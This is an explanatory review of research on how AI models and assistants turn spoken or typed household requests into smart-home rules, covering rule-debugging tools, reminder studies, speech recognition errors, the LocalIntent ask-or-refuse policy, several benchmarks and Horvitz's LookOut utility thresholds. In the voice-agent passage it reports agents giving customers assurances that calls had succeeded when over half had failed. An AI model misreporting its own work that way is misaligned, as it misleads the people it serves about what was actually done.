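- An entrance gate sometimes stayed open at night.

The blind and the light in the bright room each needed an extra condition, and the winter light needed a different setting. The garage door and the gate each needed a new rule, and people would discover those two problems only some time after they happened.

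Zhang and colleagues divided debugging into four stages: noticing the problem, finding its cause, proposing a change and refining it. They observed 16 obstacles across these stages, and people who had only the list of rules and an editor often failed to overcome them. Some confusions had already come up in 45 pilot interviews. For example, when a shade opened at the wrong time, people didn't know whether to change the rule for opening it or the one for closing it. The researchers solved this by letting people choose from whole sentences, such as one asking that "open the shade" not happen automatically in certain situations. Even experts can confuse events with states, and the paper's description of the participants' tutorial has the two labels swapped.

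A third of the participants used the plain editor. Another third used a tool that showed a timeline of the house, where they marked when an action shouldn't have happened or should have happened and didn't. The rest only chose the device and the kind of mistake, and the software worked out the times from what they had done by hand. For example, the software could count an automatic opening of the shade as a mistake if the person closed it within a minute, and could treat an opening by hand as a time when the shade should have opened by itself.

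Both tools then searched for changes to the rules that would have fixed at least 30% of the mistakes. A change could add or remove a condition, or add or remove a whole rule. Trying every possible change against the recorded history would have taken far too long. Instead, the software left blanks in the rules, expressed the goal as a logical formula, and used a solver to find ways of filling the blanks that met it. It then ranked the results:

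score = missing actions fixed + unwanted actions fixed − other actions lost − 0.25 × extra actions added

The formula penalizes extra actions less because people in the pilots often forgot to mark every time they had wanted something to happen, and so were sometimes pleased with the additions. It makes no similar allowance for unwanted actions that people forgot to mark. Suppose a rule has turned the porch light off at eleven on 30 nights, the daughter was out on four of them, and her father marks only the two he remembers. Adding "if everyone is home" fixes those two but also cancels the other two, which count as losses, so it scores 0. If it rained on only the two nights he marked, "if it isn't raining" scores 2 and ranks first. Deleting the rule scores −26. The father can still choose the sensible change because he sees the list and what each change would have done on past nights, but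 an assistant that applied the top suggestion without asking would make the porch light depend on the weather.

The three groups differed significantly on the bright-room light, the garage door and the gate. On each, people who marked the timeline did better than people with the plain editor (p < 0.01 for each). The groups didn't differ significantly on the blind or the winter light, but with only about ten people per group, a moderate benefit on those two tasks could easily have gone undetected. The blind and the bright-room light needed the same kind of repair, so it isn't obvious why the tools helped with only one of them.

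How much a history display helps seems to depend on whether it is connected to a tool that proposes repairs. Shaw (2024), in *Visual Trace Debugging of Smart Home Rules*, gave 16 people a display of which rules had run and what had triggered them. Letting them filter it to the relevant events didn't significantly improve their debugging, although results varied with the type of bug. Shaw's display helped people look for the cause, while Zhang and colleagues' tools also proposed the repair.

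Zhang and colleagues told participants what was going wrong and led them through routines in which it happened, which made the problem much easier to notice than it would be at home. Even the tool that learns from manual corrections needs someone to report a problem first. If the daughter gets home at half past eleven and switches the porch light on by hand, the software could use that to work out when the light should have come on, but only after someone had selected that light and asked for it to come on automatically more often. She would have to mention it to her father, who would have to remember that he once asked for a rule.

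## How people phrase rules in everyday language: the 2026 reminder studies

In most of the experiments so far, people read other people's rules or assembled their own from a menu. Chan and colleagues let participants use their own words. In the first of their two studies, 40 people in the United States typed requests for reminders into a chat window. Each person worked through six situations, starting with a reminder of their own choosing. The other five were short stories, such as one about a retired teacher who worries after leaving home that the stove is still on. Seven of the 240 conversations reached a limit of two attempts, which left 233 reminders.

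A reminder only delivers a message, so a wrong one usually does less harm than a door that unlocks at the wrong time. But the software has to work out the right moment for each in much the same way.

### From a chat to a stored function

The first version of the system handled each request in four steps, using OpenAI's GPT-4o family of language models:

1. A chat assistant asks for whatever is missing from "what" and "when", one question at a time. It then restates the reminder and asks the user to confirm it.
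2. A second model condenses the conversation into one sentence beginning "Remind me to" and fills in the date, time, recurrence and priority. If the user gave no details, it assumes today, once and medium priority.
3. A third model checks whether the home's sensors can detect the "when". Clock times always pass. "Before" an activity fails, because no sensor reports that someone is about to do something.
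4. A fourth model writes the trigger function, which returns true when the reminder is due and false otherwise.

The defaults in step 2 would turn the porch-light request into a rule for tonight only, but in practice the assistant usually asked first whether the rule should repeat.

The user confirms the read-back sentence in step 1, but the software writes the function in the background after the assistant has ended the conversation. The user can therefore confirm a good sentence and still get a function that does something else.

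### Why the stove function needs a memory

Each function receives the time, the sensor readings, the activity the home currently recognises (such as "sleeping") and a small store of data that is kept between checks. The stove function saves the earlier reading in this store and compares it with the later one to detect the door opening.

Suppose the stove is on, the software checks once a minute, and someone stands in the doorway looking for their keys:

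| Check | Door now | Stored reading | With the store | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8:00 | Closed | Closed | No reminder | No reminder |
| 8:01 | Open | Closed | Reminder | Reminder |
| 8:02 | Open | Open | No reminder | Reminder |
| 8:03 | Closed | Open | No reminder | No reminder |

The function still has gaps that a plain-English restatement wouldn't reveal. It doesn't detect which way anyone is walking, so it also sends the reminder when someone comes home while dinner is cooking. It misses a door that opens and shuts between two checks. It also treats any current through either of two kitchen plugs as the stove being on, so a toaster with a standby light might count.

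### Where the wording and the sensors didn't match

Of the 233 reminders, 165 depended mainly on the clock, 47 on an activity such as eating or arriving home, and 8 on a single sensor. The other 13 needed a sequence of events, such as the microwave starting, stopping and then staying shut. When people made up their own reminders, 82 of 84 used a time.

Some of the clock times were second choices, however. In the stove situation, 19 conversations began with the user asking for a reminder before or when leaving the house. The system often rejected these requests, but only after the user had confirmed the reminder. People then tended to ask for a fixed time instead, which doesn't help on a day when they leave early. A reminder triggered by the front door would have suited them better, but the system didn't suggest one.

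Mentioning an appliance caused a different problem. When someone asked about food in the microwave, the software tended to base the trigger on the microwave's sensors, even if the person had given a time. Twelve people described a sequence, such as a reminder three minutes after the food was done, and the software got only two of the twelve right.

The activity labels were also too coarse for some requests. The system recognised "eating" but not "dinner", so a reminder to take supplements after dinner could arrive after lunch. The function could have combined eating with the time of day, but the software didn't do this reliably. In the story about a daughter who leaves breakfast in the fridge for her mother, the software sometimes set the reminder to go off when the mother was already eating and would hardly need it.

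Other errors involved information the user had stated plainly. The software lost explicit clock times, and in one case it correctly detected that someone had woken up but left out the one-hour delay they had asked for.

Overall, 106 of the 233 functions (45.5%) were correct. Participants still gave the system an average usability score of 79.8 out of 100, but they had only experienced the conversation and never saw a reminder arrive at the wrong time. A pleasant conversation is therefore weak evidence that the stored rule is right.

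### The revised system

For the second study, Chan and colleagues switched to GPT-5 for the chat and the code and GPT-4.1 for the summary. They put the current date and the meanings of phrases like "after dinner" into the instructions, described where each sensor was, and required the code to include any delay the user requested.

They also moved the check on what the home could detect into the conversation. The assistant now had a list of detectable events and could offer one straight away. For example, it could ask whether to send the reminder when the microwave finished or at a specific time. It asked for the most important missing detail, confirmed its interpretation and gave a final summary. The average length of a conversation fell from 4.1 exchanges to 3.3.

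Ten new people then worked through the same six situations. The table shows the number of correct functions, with a separate row for reminders that people made up themselves, including any they made up during one of the stories.

| Reminder | First study | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food in the microwave | 4 of 31 | 7 of 9 |
| Stove left on | 12 of 25 | 7 of 8 |
| Mother's breakfast | 7 of 32 | 8 of 8 |
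| Washing hands after work | 23 of 30 | 6 of 8 |
| Supplements after dinner | 22 of 31 | 4 of 9 |
| People's own reminders | 38 of 84 | 14 of 18 |
| All | 106 of 233 (45.5%) | 46 of 60 (76.7%) |

Chan and colleagues credit the better questions for much of the improvement with the microwave. This is plausible, but the models, instructions and sensor descriptions changed at the same time, and no group used the new models with the old conversation. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the better questions from the effect of GPT-5.

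### What 76.7% measures

The researchers judged a function correct only if its code fully matched what the person wanted by the end of the conversation, so a function with the right task but the wrong hour counted as wrong. Nobody ran the functions in a real home, where sensors can be noisy and routines change.

Success was judged by what the person wanted by the end. If someone wanted a reminder at the door but gave up and settled for eight o'clock, code that set the reminder for eight o'clock would count as a success. The 45.5% therefore probably overstates how well the first system did. The second system rejected fewer requests for reminders on leaving home, so the real improvement may be larger than the measured one.

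The second study covered only 60 reminders, though. If they were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 65% to 86%, but the true uncertainty is greater because each person contributed six. An overall improvement still seems likely. The results for single situations are weak evidence, and the drop for supplements could easily be chance. Even at 76.7%, nearly one in four stored functions was wrong after a conversation designed to clarify and confirm it.

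The assistant's questions can also influence what people ask for. In the first study, the assistant kept asking whether a reminder was for "just this once, or every time", and people fitted their answers to those two options even when they needed something more conditional. The question "Tonight, or every night?" would similarly limit someone who wants the porch light off at eleven until a visitor goes home.

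### What speech adds

Everyone in the reminder studies typed, but a spoken request first has to pass through speech recognition, where a single wrong word can matter. If the software transcribes "turn the porch light off at eleven" with "seven" in place of "eleven", it gets six of the seven words right, but the light goes off four hours early every night.

*Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss by having people read out instructions for computer tasks. On one set of desktop tasks, the same software agent averaged 61.8% with written instructions and between 55.4% and 58.9% with speech, depending on the recogniser. On another set, the share of wrongly transcribed words predicted task success poorly (a correlation of 0.22). Checking whether each requirement had survived transcription predicted it better (0.47). For a stored rule, that would mean checking the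 hour, the device and any exception.

Hesitations seem to matter less than one might expect. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features* (2026, title shortened) compared 13 speakers and found that the one with the most interruptions, repetitions and "ums" had a fairly average number of transcription errors. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small language models on maths, coding and multiple-choice questions. Rewriting the questions as casual speech cut accuracy by 7.4% in relative terms, and deleting the fillers afterwards recovered none of the loss. Having software compress the spoken version cut accuracy by 24.1%, partly because the compression sometimes changed the question. An assistant that tidies up speech before interpreting it could similarly lose a condition such as "unless someone's still out".

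Voice assistants also pick up speech that isn't meant for them. *Reject or Not?* (2025) gives the example of someone muttering that it's cold today and the assistant treating the remark as a command to the thermostat.

The speaker may also have no screen to check the result on. In *Convo* (Van Brummelen, Weng and colleagues, 2020), 45 people built small programs by voice, by typing or with a choice of both. They valued speech for its efficiency and text for its precision. The researchers suggested adding visual displays to reduce mental effort.

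Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, show how misleading a spoken assurance can be. In their tests, a simulated customer called voice agents about utility bills and considered 2,072 calls successful, but 1,122 of those (54%) had failed, often because the agent had not made the right change to the account. Real customers might be more suspicious, but they couldn't see the account during the call either. A television in the background cut the completion rate from 38.7% to 8.6%, as some agents answered the broadcast.

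Asking again doesn't always solve these problems, since the assistant can mishear the answer too. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) warns against counting a request for clarification as a recovered task.

### How much a command leaves out

People also shorten what they say once they think the listener knows what they mean. *PEC-Home* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) imitates this with a set of household commands. Each of the set's 1,780 dialogues contains four versions of a command, from a full instruction to set the bedroom air conditioner to 26 degrees at ten down to a request to "take care of" the air conditioner tonight. The table shows how often GPT-4o produced the right operation in simulated three-person households, with and without access to earlier commands.

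| Level | What the command leaves out | Command alone | With earlier commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | 56.0% | 93.1% |
| 2 | The room | 5.1% | 92.7% |
| 3 | The room, the operation and its settings | 1.0% | 76.1% |
| 4 | Everything but the device | 1.3% | 55.7% |

The scores for the command alone are a poor measure of the model's ability. The simulated home has nine rooms with overlapping sets of devices, so a person who heard only a level 2 command would often have to guess too. The test also scores only device operations, so a model that sensibly asked "which room?" would be marked as failing.

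The last column is more informative because it shows the results when the software could search earlier commands for the missing details. The software recovered the room almost every time, but at level 4 it still got 44% of commands wrong. Shan and colleagues examined 100 errors made by a smaller model with the same access to earlier commands. In 38, the model did not use the relevant history, and in 39 it left out the room or picked the wrong one. In one example, the user had previously chosen 7:13, but the model set 7:00.

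GPT-4o wrote the commands, based on research into how people shorten references in conversation. All ten models tested date from 2024. Newer models would probably search the history better, but they still couldn't recover a preference that nobody had stated, such as whether the porch light should stay on for a late arrival.

Real commands may also be easier than these. In *MiCU*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for Xiaomi's smart-home app. It was right on 94.6% of 9,000 labelled commands from user logs, but those commands were for immediate control, not stored rules.

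### AwareAuto: rules from speech and gesture

An earlier system, AwareAuto, let people set up complex automations with speech and gestures. *Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how it combines the user's words with the time, their position and what they are pointing at, so someone can point at a lamp and ask for "this light at this time every day". The system works out the logic of the rule in plain language, then translates it into instructions for the devices.

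The system produced a correct rule for 91.7% of 205 descriptions from an earlier study in a physical smart home. The researchers had used the same descriptions to work out what the system needed to handle, so this figure isn't comparable with Chan and colleagues' 76.7%. Accuracy fell to 6 out of 10 on rules that combined several kinds of complexity.

The failures resemble the bugs in hand-written rules. One user asked the system to turn on "the light next to me" when they read. The system chose the lamp that was beside them when they created the rule, so the wrong lamp would come on if they later read somewhere else. Another request covered five o'clock on weekdays and weekends, but the system required the day to be a weekday and a weekend day at once, so the rule could never run.

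Ten people then created 50 complex rules in a virtual living room, where a panel displayed each rule in plain language. They got 38 right on the first attempt and the other 12 within five rounds by rephrasing the request or editing the text on the panel. After the system misread where one person was pointing, they named devices in words for the rest of the session. People can evidently learn to be more explicit when they see a mistake straight away. Someone who speaks a rule to an assistant without a screen may not discover a mistake until the rule runs.

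## Command, rule, question or refusal: the LocalIntent system

People who used AwareAuto or the reminder assistant had already decided to set something up. A household assistant can't assume that, so it must first decide whether a request calls for an immediate action, a stored rule, a question or a refusal. In October 2026 Liu and colleagues set out a policy for this decision in LocalIntent, their system for smart buildings, and tested how well small language models followed it.

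### The decision policy

The policy depends on whether the request has a "supported completion". This is a version that uses only the devices, sensors and settings the building has, fits the system's format for commands or rules, and doesn't change what the user asked for. The assistant then works through four steps:

1. If no supported version exists, refuse.
2. If one exists but something needed is missing, ask.
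3. If the request is complete and lasting, store a rule.
4. Otherwise, act now.

Checking for impossible requests first avoids pointless questions. If no sensor can detect the trigger, there is no reason to ask which lamp the speaker meant.

The table applies the policy to four versions of the porch-light request. It assumes that the house has one connected porch light and that the software treats the clock as a sensor.

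| Request | Response | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Turn the porch light off" | Act now | The device and action are clear, and nothing suggests a later time |
| "Turn the porch light off at eleven every night" | Store a rule | The trigger, the action and the repetition are all clear |
| "Turn the porch light off at eleven" | Ask "Tonight, or every night?" | Only one of the two answers calls for a lasting rule |
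| "Turn the porch light off when the neighbours go to bed" | Refuse | No sensor in the house can detect this |

The third response depends on the assistant treating repetition as required information. LocalIntent's rule format has no field for how long a rule should last, so software that only checked for empty fields would find nothing missing and might store a nightly rule. If the user answers "tonight", the assistant would strictly have to refuse, because LocalIntent runs commands immediately and keeps rules indefinitely, with no way to do something once at a later time.

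The format also allows only one trigger and one action. The trigger consists of a sensor, a comparison and a threshold, such as "temperature at least 26", with no separate condition. The assistant can't store "every night at eleven, if everyone is home", and dropping the condition would change the request. Under the policy, the assistant should refuse, which is safer than silently storing the simpler rule. But if the speaker never mentions the daughter who works late, the request looks complete and the assistant stores it. The policy also has no step for a rule that is possible but too risky.

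### Routing, generation and checking

LocalIntent handles each request in three stages:

1. **Routing.** A language model labels the request "ordinary" or "rule". If it returns anything else, the software chooses a label by looking for time-related words.
2. **Generation.** The same model writes the output, using instructions for that label. For an ordinary request it can write a command, a question or a refusal. For a rule it must write exactly one trigger and one action.
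3. **Checking.** A fixed program, with no language model in it, checks the structure of the output and whether the building has the devices, sensors, actions and settings it names. The program blocks any output that fails.

Once the model has labelled a request as a rule, it can no longer return a question or a refusal. It therefore has to detect an unclear rule request before writing the rule and send it down the ordinary branch. If it labels "turn the porch light off at eleven" as a rule, the next stage has to produce one, even though the speaker may have meant only tonight. The search for time words could make the same mistake, since it doesn't check whether a request is complete or possible.

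Liu and colleagues also tried giving the model one chance to repair a blocked output. To be accepted, a repair had to pass the same checks, and it could change the type of response, the device or the action only if the error report gave a reason. Across about 620 outputs, the number with the right action and settings rose by a net 27, mostly for ordinary requests. The repair step can't fix errors that the checker doesn't detect.

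### Results with four small models

The researchers wrote 101 ordinary requests for one building, of which 54 called for a command, 31 for a question and 16 for a refusal. They also wrote 54 rule requests. They ran four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on a laptop. Models this small can run without sending anything to a cloud service.

For comparison, the same models used a simpler two-stage method that chose one of the four responses for each request and then wrote the output. Its instructions gave less guidance about each response. The table shows average results across the four models.

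| What the model got right | Plainer method | LocalIntent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rule requests** | | |
| That the request was a rule | 49.1% | 98.6% |
| The trigger's sensor, the device and the action | 26.4% | 80.6% |
| The exact trigger, the action and its settings | 5.6% | 44.9% |
| **Ordinary requests** | | |
| The device and the action | 39.6% | 53.2% |
| The action and its settings | 30.7% | 42.8% |
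| Whether to ask for clarification | 57.9% | 62.1% |

LocalIntent did better on all three rule measures with every model, but the two methods differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which change helped. The first row may have favoured LocalIntent because of what each method did when it failed to produce a valid label. The plainer method defaulted to asking a question, which was always wrong for the rule requests, while LocalIntent searched for time words, which would often have been right.

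The improvement on ordinary requests was smaller. Two models got better at deciding whether to ask a clarifying question, and the other two got worse. An assistant that never asked anything would have scored 53% or 69% on this measure, depending on whether refusals count as needing clarification, so a score of 62.1% isn't impressive. The researchers also didn't score the wording of the questions, so a model that correctly decided to ask would get the point even if its question was useless.

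### Why a valid rule can be the wrong rule

The checker checks a rule against what the building can do, but it can't detect whether the rule matches what the speaker meant. If someone says "eleven" and the model writes "ten", the rule is still valid. In the test, 511 of the 620 outputs passed the checker, but 277 of those (54%) differed from the reference answer on at least one measure.

Some of those 277 may have been acceptable. For example, five of the rule requests had two reasonable actions, and each appeared twice in the test with a different action marked as correct. A model that gave the same sensible answer both times would have been marked wrong once. The matching was also strict, so a trigger threshold that was off by one degree counted as wrong.

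Most of the wrong rules were nearly right, which makes the errors harder for a user to notice. Of the 216 rule outputs, 174 had the right sensor, device and action, but only 97 had the exact trigger, action and settings. So at least 77 had the right main parts but a wrong detail, such as the threshold. If a user asks for a fan to start at 26 degrees and the rule starts it at 28, the room could be stuffy all summer before anyone finds the cause.

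### What the test left out

All 54 rule requests were clear and possible to carry out. The policy covers when to ask about a rule and when to refuse one, but Liu and colleagues tested questions and refusals only on requests that weren't for lasting rules. This is the most important gap for casual speech, because the test excluded unclear, possibly lasting requests like the porch-light one.

It also makes the 98.6% hard to interpret. A program that called every request a rule would have scored 100% on that measure. LocalIntent's models didn't do that, or they would have failed the ordinary commands. But they could have been too quick to treat incomplete requests as rules, and the test included no incomplete requests that would have shown this.

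Some examples in the prompts also shared wording with the test requests, so Liu and colleagues describe the figures as performance during prompt development and don't claim the same accuracy on new requests. They tested only one building and ran each request once per model and method.

### Refusing what a home can't do

Earlier work had tested impossible requests, mainly for immediate commands. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on instructions for 100 simulated homes. Some instructions named a device that the home didn't have or a function that the device lacked, and the model was supposed to return an error code. GPT-4o did so for 79% of single impossible instructions, but when a request combined several, it got none of the 97 such requests completely right.

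That 0% understates GPT-4o's ability, because one wrong part failed the whole request. When individual parts earned credit, it scored 55%. With four worked examples in the prompt, it got 62% of the combined requests completely right. Much of the original failure was therefore probably due to the lack of examples showing how to answer. Models have also improved considerably since.

An error code also doesn't tell the user what to do next. If the porch has two lights, one more word from the speaker would solve the problem, but if neither is connected, nothing the speaker says will help. LocalIntent separates these cases by asking in the first and refusing in the second. Two other recent systems combine them:

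- Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartIntent*, label both unclear requests and requests for missing devices as needing clarification. Extra training improved a small model's handling of clarification by 22.8 percentage points, but with a shared label, that figure can't show whether the model could tell the two cases apart.
- Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026), in *Trail*, return the same error for both. Their system chooses a room, a device and an operation from lists, multiplies the three probabilities and refuses if the result is below 0.27.

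Trail's threshold could let a guess through. Suppose the model gives the porch a probability of 0.95, each of its two lights 0.48, and "turn off" 0.95:

confidence = 0.95 × 0.48 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43

This is above 0.27, so Trail would switch off one of the two lights more or less at random. The model can reduce this risk by giving some probability to "none of these", and Trail correctly refused in the researchers' example, which had lights in two different rooms. Even then, asking which light the user meant would have been more useful than returning an error.

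Refusing a scheduled request is harder, because the device may exist while the timing makes no sense. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with contradictory times. In a porch-light version, someone would say at ten o'clock, "It's nine now, so turn the porch light off in two hours." The model had to point out the contradiction. GPT-4.1 did so in 6 of 50 tasks, while GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before it answers, did so in all 50. On possible requests for a set time, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 50% of tasks and GPT-5.1 in 60%, so GPT-5.1 was better at spotting impossible schedules than at setting up possible ones.

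Seo and colleagues counted these contradictions as impossible requests, but LocalIntent's policy would treat at least some of them as unclear. The light could go off at eleven or at midnight, so a supported version exists, and the assistant should ask which time the speaker wants. The tasks in Seo and colleagues' study also involved scheduling one-time actions, so they don't test refusals to create lasting rules.

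The study helps explain why delayed actions cause so much trouble. When a direct command failed, the simulator returned an error and the model could try again. More than 40% of the successful direct-control tasks included such a recovery. When the model scheduled a command, the simulator confirmed only that it had stored the schedule, and sent no message if the command later failed. When the researchers had the simulator report those failures immediately, the model recovered in 55–67% of cases. A real assistant can't get that report when it stores a rule, because the failure may be weeks away.

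### Larger models on unclear and scheduled requests

*SMH-Bench* (2026), a test from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, covers both unclear requests and lasting rules, and evaluates some models much larger than LocalIntent's. Its 1,100 tasks in simulated homes include 150 ambiguous requests, such as "The room is too dark", and 150 scheduled tasks. In one version, the model received a full description of the home and answered directly. In the other, it started with a list of rooms and devices and used software tools to look up the rest.

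| Model | Ambiguous: direct | Ambiguous: with tools | Scheduled: direct | Scheduled: with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 92.0% | 70.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3% | 91.3% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 84.7% | 65.3% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.3% | 85.3% | 52.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.7% | 72.0% | 24.0% | 21.3% |

Model size clearly helps, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did far worse on scheduled tasks than the others. But the best score on those tasks was only 70.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's direct score fell from 77.3% in small homes to 56.7% in a home with 135 devices. The successors to these models probably do better. The scores aren't directly comparable with LocalIntent's 44.9%, because the rules in these tests could include several devices and a condition as well as a trigger.

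Twelve of the 13 models tested handled ambiguous requests better with tools, including all five in the table. *SMH-Bench* attributes this to models being able to look up missing details, but the models already had a full description of the home in the direct version. The gain may have come from working in steps, or from being able to reply in ordinary language instead of a strict format. Tools didn't help consistently with scheduled tasks.

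The rule format in *SMH-Bench* can store a one-time future action. Its time trigger has separate fields for the second, minute, hour, day of the month, month, day of the week and year. A rule for "tonight at eleven" includes today's date, while a rule for "every night at eleven" leaves the date open. A model that receives the porch-light request therefore has to choose explicitly between a one-time and a repeating rule, and software could then check that choice with the user.

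Models also differed in the mistakes they made when deciding whether to ask for clarification. In the direct version, GPT-5.4 asked 60 times when it should have acted, and acted 25 times when it should have asked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked unnecessarily only 14 times, but acted 46 times when it should have asked. Every model was told to act if only one interpretation was possible and to ask if there were several, so a written policy alone doesn't produce consistent behaviour. Which error matters more depends partly on how much an interruption disrupts the user.

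The scheduled tasks, like LocalIntent's rule requests, seem to give credit only for storing a rule. In one task, the user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever sensors detected someone. The model checked the sensors, apparently found that they covered only part of the area, and asked the user to confirm. It failed the task because it hadn't stored a rule. Many households would probably prefer that question to a rule that leaves part of the stairs dark.

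Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to everyday use in *MIST*, with synthetic spoken conversations in which people also create, change and delete routines. They instructed models to ask about anything ambiguous and "never guess". Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 10.6% of the cases where it should have asked, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 93.3%. However, Pro failed to respond correctly in 73% of cases where it only had to confirm a valid request, so its low miss rate doesn't show that it asked only when necessary. The ambiguities were about which room or device the speaker meant, never about whether a routine should repeat.

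All three Gemini models in the study had error rates above 70% when the right response was to say that a device or routine didn't exist. This matters when someone wants to delete a rule. If the father asks the assistant to delete "the porch routine" but had saved it as "bedtime", he needs to hear that no routine has that name. Otherwise he may think he has cancelled it, and the light will still go off at eleven that night.

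## When a question is worth the interruption: the LookOut calendar assistant

Under LocalIntent's policy, the assistant asks whenever a needed detail is missing, without considering how much the question will bother the user. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes a much older system that did consider this. The system, LookOut, was a Microsoft research project that helped people schedule meetings from their email.

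### How LookOut worked

When someone opened a message in Outlook, Microsoft's email program, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to make an appointment or check their calendar. It then had three options:

- It could do nothing, and leave an icon on the screen for the user to click if they wanted help.
- It could ask whether the user wanted an appointment.
- It could go ahead, which meant finding a date and time in the message, opening the calendar and filling in a draft for the user to edit and save.

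If the message didn't give an exact time, LookOut opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month. Horvitz recommends that software in general do less when it is uncertain, but do that part correctly.

The probability came from a text classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort messages into groups. Its first training set had about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. The share is probably lower in most inboxes, so LookOut may have overestimated how often people wanted help, at least until it adapted to its user. It could adapt by recording which messages the user had open shortly before turning to the calendar.

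### From a probability to a decision

Horvitz gives each possible outcome a value, called a utility, between zero and one. The best option has the highest average value, given the probability *p* that the user wants the appointment. He doesn't publish LookOut's values, so the ones below are invented.

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
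| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Asking is slightly worse than acting when the user wants the appointment, because it takes a moment to answer. It is much better than acting when they don't. The average values are:

act = 1.0*p* + 0.0(1 − *p*) = *p*

ask = 0.9*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 + 0.1*p*

do nothing = 0.4*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.6*p*

Setting "ask" equal to "do nothing" gives *p* = 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Setting "act" equal to "ask" gives *p* = 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. So LookOut should do nothing below 29%, ask between 29% and 89%, and act above 89%. Both thresholds have the same form:

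threshold = loss / (loss + gain)

Here "loss" is how much worse the bolder of the two options is when the user doesn't want the appointment, and "gain" is how much better it is when they do. Between asking and acting, the loss is 0.8 and the gain is 0.1, so the assistant has to be quite sure the user wants the appointment before it acts without asking.

The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is busy and this lowers the value of asking by 0.1 either way, the range for asking shrinks to between 43% and 78%. If the value drops by 0.24 instead, asking is never the best option, and LookOut should act above about 62% and otherwise do nothing. Horvitz gives similar examples for acting. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting, while someone in a hurry loses more if help doesn't come, which lowers it.

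Timing also matters. Horvitz timed how long several people spent on a message before turning to the calendar, and found that they waited longer after longer messages, up to a limit. LookOut delayed its offers to match this pattern. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a paper on email alerts from the same year, weighs the disruption of interrupting against the harm of waiting. In the porch-light example, the light should go off tonight under either reading, so the assistant can turn it off and wait until the next day to ask "Every night?"

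The paper reports no test of whether the thresholds led to choices people liked. Users could change the utilities or set the two thresholds themselves, but they would have needed some idea of what a question was worth to them.

### Extending the calculation to a rule

LookOut's mistakes did little harm because the user saw each wrong draft and could close it. A wrong rule keeps firing, so a question that prevents one is more useful the longer the rule would have run. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how the method extends to a lasting rule.

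Suppose the assistant's best guess at the rule has a 10% chance of being wrong. Each right firing is worth 1, each wrong firing loses 2, and asking a question costs 1.5, once. If the user always answers correctly, then:

without asking = 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 per firing

with asking = 1 per firing, minus 1.5 for the question

Asking therefore gains 0.3 each time the rule fires, for as long as an error would have gone unnoticed. The question itself loses 1.5, so asking breaks even after five firings and comes out ahead from the sixth. For a single command, the gain of 0.3 is smaller than the loss of 1.5, so the assistant should act without asking.

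Someone who says "no, just tonight" still wants the light off, so the assistant can turn it off, whereas LookOut had nothing more to do once its user said no. In the 10% of cases where the guess was wrong, asking therefore turns a loss of 2 into a benefit of 1, a difference of 3.

In general, asking pays when:

unnoticed firings × chance of error × (benefit + loss) > cost of the question

The table shows how likely an error has to be before the same question is worth asking.

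| Firings before anyone notices | Chance of error at which asking breaks even |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 30 | 1.7% |
| 182 (every night from October to March) | 0.3% |

If an assistant is 90% sure which lamp "the porch light" means, it can reasonably switch that lamp off now and see whether anyone objects. It should ask which lamp the user means before creating a nightly rule, even if it is just as sure.

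Only firings where the two readings differ count towards the five. If the rule is missing an exception for the daughter's late shift on Thursdays, the light still works correctly on the other six nights. Under the same assumptions, it then takes five Thursdays for the question to be worth the interruption.

### How the assumptions change the answer

**People may answer wrongly.** They might mishear the question, or the assistant might mishear them. In the reminder studies, people who wanted something more complicated also chose one of the two answers the assistant offered. If one answer in twenty leads to the wrong rule, the benefit of asking falls from 0.3 to 0.15 per firing, and it takes ten firings to make up for the interruption. If one in ten does, the assistant is no better informed than before, so asking only interrupts the user.

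**People may tire of questions.** The porch-light request had twelve candidate rules, and an assistant could ask about the repetition, the exception and the end date in turn. Each extra question must prevent enough of the remaining errors to justify the interruption. A question that addresses a 2% chance of error saves 0.06 per firing, so the rule must fire 25 times to offset an interruption penalty of 1.5. The penalty probably also rises with each question, and annoyed people may agree to anything, which makes their answers less useful.

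**People may notice the error at once.** If a living-room lamp goes off while the family is watching television, someone will complain on the first night. The case for asking then depends mostly on how hard the rule is to fix. With a 10% chance of error and one wrong firing, asking breaks even only if the repair scores 12 for trouble, eight times as much as the question. Saying "no, leave it on, and cancel that rule" is much less trouble than that, if the assistant understands it. The porch light is a worse case because the speaker is likely to be in bed at eleven and may not notice the error.

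**The assistant may misjudge its own uncertainty.** If it puts the chance of error at 1% when it's really 10%, it will calculate that a question is worth asking only if the rule runs at least 50 times. It would then skip the question for a rule due to run for a month, although asking would have been worthwhile after the first week. LookOut's classifier was trained to estimate one particular probability, which is much easier than estimating the chance of misinterpreting any request a household might make.

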